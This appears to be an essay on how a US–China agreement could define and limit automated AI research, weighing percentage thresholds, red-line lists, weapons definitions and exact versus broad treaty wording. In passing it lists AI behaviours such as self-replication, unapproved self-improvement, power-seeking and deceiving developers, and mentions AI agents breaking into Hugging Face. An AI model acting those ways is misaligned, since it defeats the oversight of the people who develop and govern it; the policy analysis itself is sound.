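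Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided over red lines. One interviewee, a forecasting researcher, warned that a concrete red line becomes decoupled from the danger it is meant to prevent. A score on a particular test, for example, is easy to measure, but a laboratory could start recursive self-improvement without reaching that score, or reach it without starting recursive self-improvement. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody knows how to measure it.

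Field and her colleagues took their term for AI that automates AI research from earlier work, where it meant a system that could replace any remote researcher at a leading company. They broadened it to systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing advanced models. By the time of the study's interviews, AI programming tools had arguably met the broad definition, while nobody had built a system that met the narrow one. If a treaty banned "automated AI research" without saying which definition applied, one side could accuse the other of a breach on the day they signed.

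Outsiders would also struggle to see a recursion begin. Of the 20 participants with a clear opinion, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. A researcher at a leading company called verification "a nightmare". Participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread doubt there about an intelligence explosion. If the Chinese government shares that doubt, it might readily sign a ban on something it considers remote but see no reason to admit inspectors. The evidence for this doubt is thin, and the sample was not random, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part. Field and colleagues show the range of opinion among researchers, but not how common each opinion is.

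A government could replace the yes-or-no test with a number, such as a rule that AI may do no more than half of AI research. Companies already publish figures of this kind. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic would have been far over a 50 percent limit by the first measure, but at only about half the limit by the second. It noted that its own models produced the ratings behind the second figure.

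OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a milestone instead of a percentage. By its own measurements, the company had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Readers can't tell from these reports which company has automated more of its research.

To check the 26 percent, an inspector would need Anthropic's internal records and a rule for deciding who led a task that a person suggested, a model carried out and another person partly rejected. A treaty limit would also change companies' incentives, because a high figure that can now impress investors would become evidence of a violation. A company could lower its figure by having employees sign off on more tasks, without otherwise changing how it worked. The figure can also change quickly, so a company might be well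 under the limit in one annual report and far over it in the next.

A measured share would be more useful if companies had to report it by a common method than if it served as a fixed threshold. Five participants in the interview study clearly preferred this kind of openness to thresholds, and one wanted compulsory reporting so that governments could see what was happening and decide as they went.

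### Lists of banned behaviour

Governments could also ban particular things that AI systems do. The best-known list is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. It would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval, and from seeking power, helping people to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks or deceiving their developers.

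A list like this applies to a model after training, when a ceiling on computation no longer has any effect. A ban on cyberattacks by AI agents would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, regardless of how much computation was used to train the agents' models. But a list misses any behaviour its authors did not foresee, and some entries leave wide exceptions. For example, if a model may change itself with explicit human approval, an engineer could approve a thousand changes in the morning and the model could make them all by evening.

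IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers, who should use tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. A rival would then have to judge whether the developer's evidence was convincing instead of proving a breach itself. Rivals could argue over that as much as over the wording of the list. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for examining the inner workings of models are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

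The talks on autonomous weapons show how a badly chosen definition can defeat a rule. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes disagreement over definitions as one of the main barriers to regulating these weapons. Critics say the American definition is so broad that it might include naval mines. Another influential definition covers only systems that expand their capabilities beyond human expectations without human help. Like China's 2018 description, it excludes nearly every weapon in use.

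Simmons-Edler and colleagues would define the weapons by how they behave. Their criteria cover a system that needs machine learning to work, has the typical risks of machine learning, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings, and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if only by giving advice. This would include a drone that switches between human control and choosing its own targets, which a term such as "fully autonomous" might leave out. They propose the criteria for choosing which weapons need closer oversight. Governments might accept such a wide definition for that purpose, but would be unlikely to accept it for a ban, because it covers many weapons they already use.

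### The case for broad wording first

Since every candidate threshold has serious defects, the United States and China could sign something broad now and define its terms later. The best argument for this is that they will not sign anything else. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their treaty and sketch a possible path to it. The two leaders would begin with a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI, including the first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. The two countries would then make confidential yearly disclosures and give advance notice of large training runs. They would start negotiating a ceiling only after that.

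Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI. They recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits. Negotiations take a long time, and the technology may have changed before they finish. A participant in the interview study said that a red line drawn too early could hold back useful work. Another expected any threshold fixed in advance to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

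The strongest reply is that a broad promise may restrain nobody while an exact agreement becomes harder to reach. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise works because breaking it damages a government's reputation. But if AI offered a decisive advantage, the gain from breaking the promise could far outweigh that damage. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. A later government might also have different aims. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it. Vague wording weakens the promise further, because a government that broke it could deny having done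 so.

Delay also makes an agreement harder to enforce. While governments discuss definitions, more chips spread around the world and states may build secret data centres. Scher and colleagues add that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive monitoring. The ozone treaties did not have this problem, since a factory that made the harmful chemicals was no harder to find in 1987 than in 1985. If efficiency improves threefold a year and governments take four years to turn a declaration into a ceiling, they will have to detect training runs 81 times smaller to prevent the same capability.

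### The case for exact wording first

Supporters of exact wording can point to the SS-19, which the Soviet Union kept because it had deployed the missile before the two sides defined "heavy missile." If "superintelligence" or "major military action" stays undefined while both countries build, the eventual definition will probably permit whatever they have built. A numerical limit would also let each government check its rival without trusting its motives, as long as inspectors had access. The limit is easier to enforce early, while a dangerous model still needs a large, visible data center.

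One argument against setting exact thresholds early is that nobody knows the right number, and a wrong one can do harm. Scher and colleagues describe their figures as guesses that need further study. A ceiling that is too high would reassure the public without preventing anything, and one that is too low would stop harmless work and give both governments a reason to leave the agreement. Insisting on a number could also prevent any agreement, leaving the two countries without even a duty to warn each other. One participant in the interview study called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is a fair description of a ceiling.

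The two cases conflict less if governments treat reporting and prohibition separately, because a mistake in a reporting threshold does little damage. If the United States and China promised to notify each other of every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that proved too low would lead to some unnecessary notices, while one that proved too high would miss some runs and could be lowered the following year. Over time, both governments would learn from the notices how much computing each new capability had taken, which they would need to know to choose a sensible ceiling. An early agreement should therefore be exact about reporting, with a number, a deadline and a named office on each side. It can leave the prohibition broad if it also sets a date for negotiating the definitions.

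Neither government could verify the notices at first, and a state that wanted to hide a run probably could. But an exact duty would leave that state no excuse if its rival found out.

How well this would work depends on how soon AI can do AI research by itself. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2033. If the earliest forecast is right, the two governments would have time for one or two rounds of reports before they needed the ban, so anyone who believes it has good reason to want a ceiling now, even a badly chosen one. If the latest is right, they would have about seven years, still less than it took to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention.
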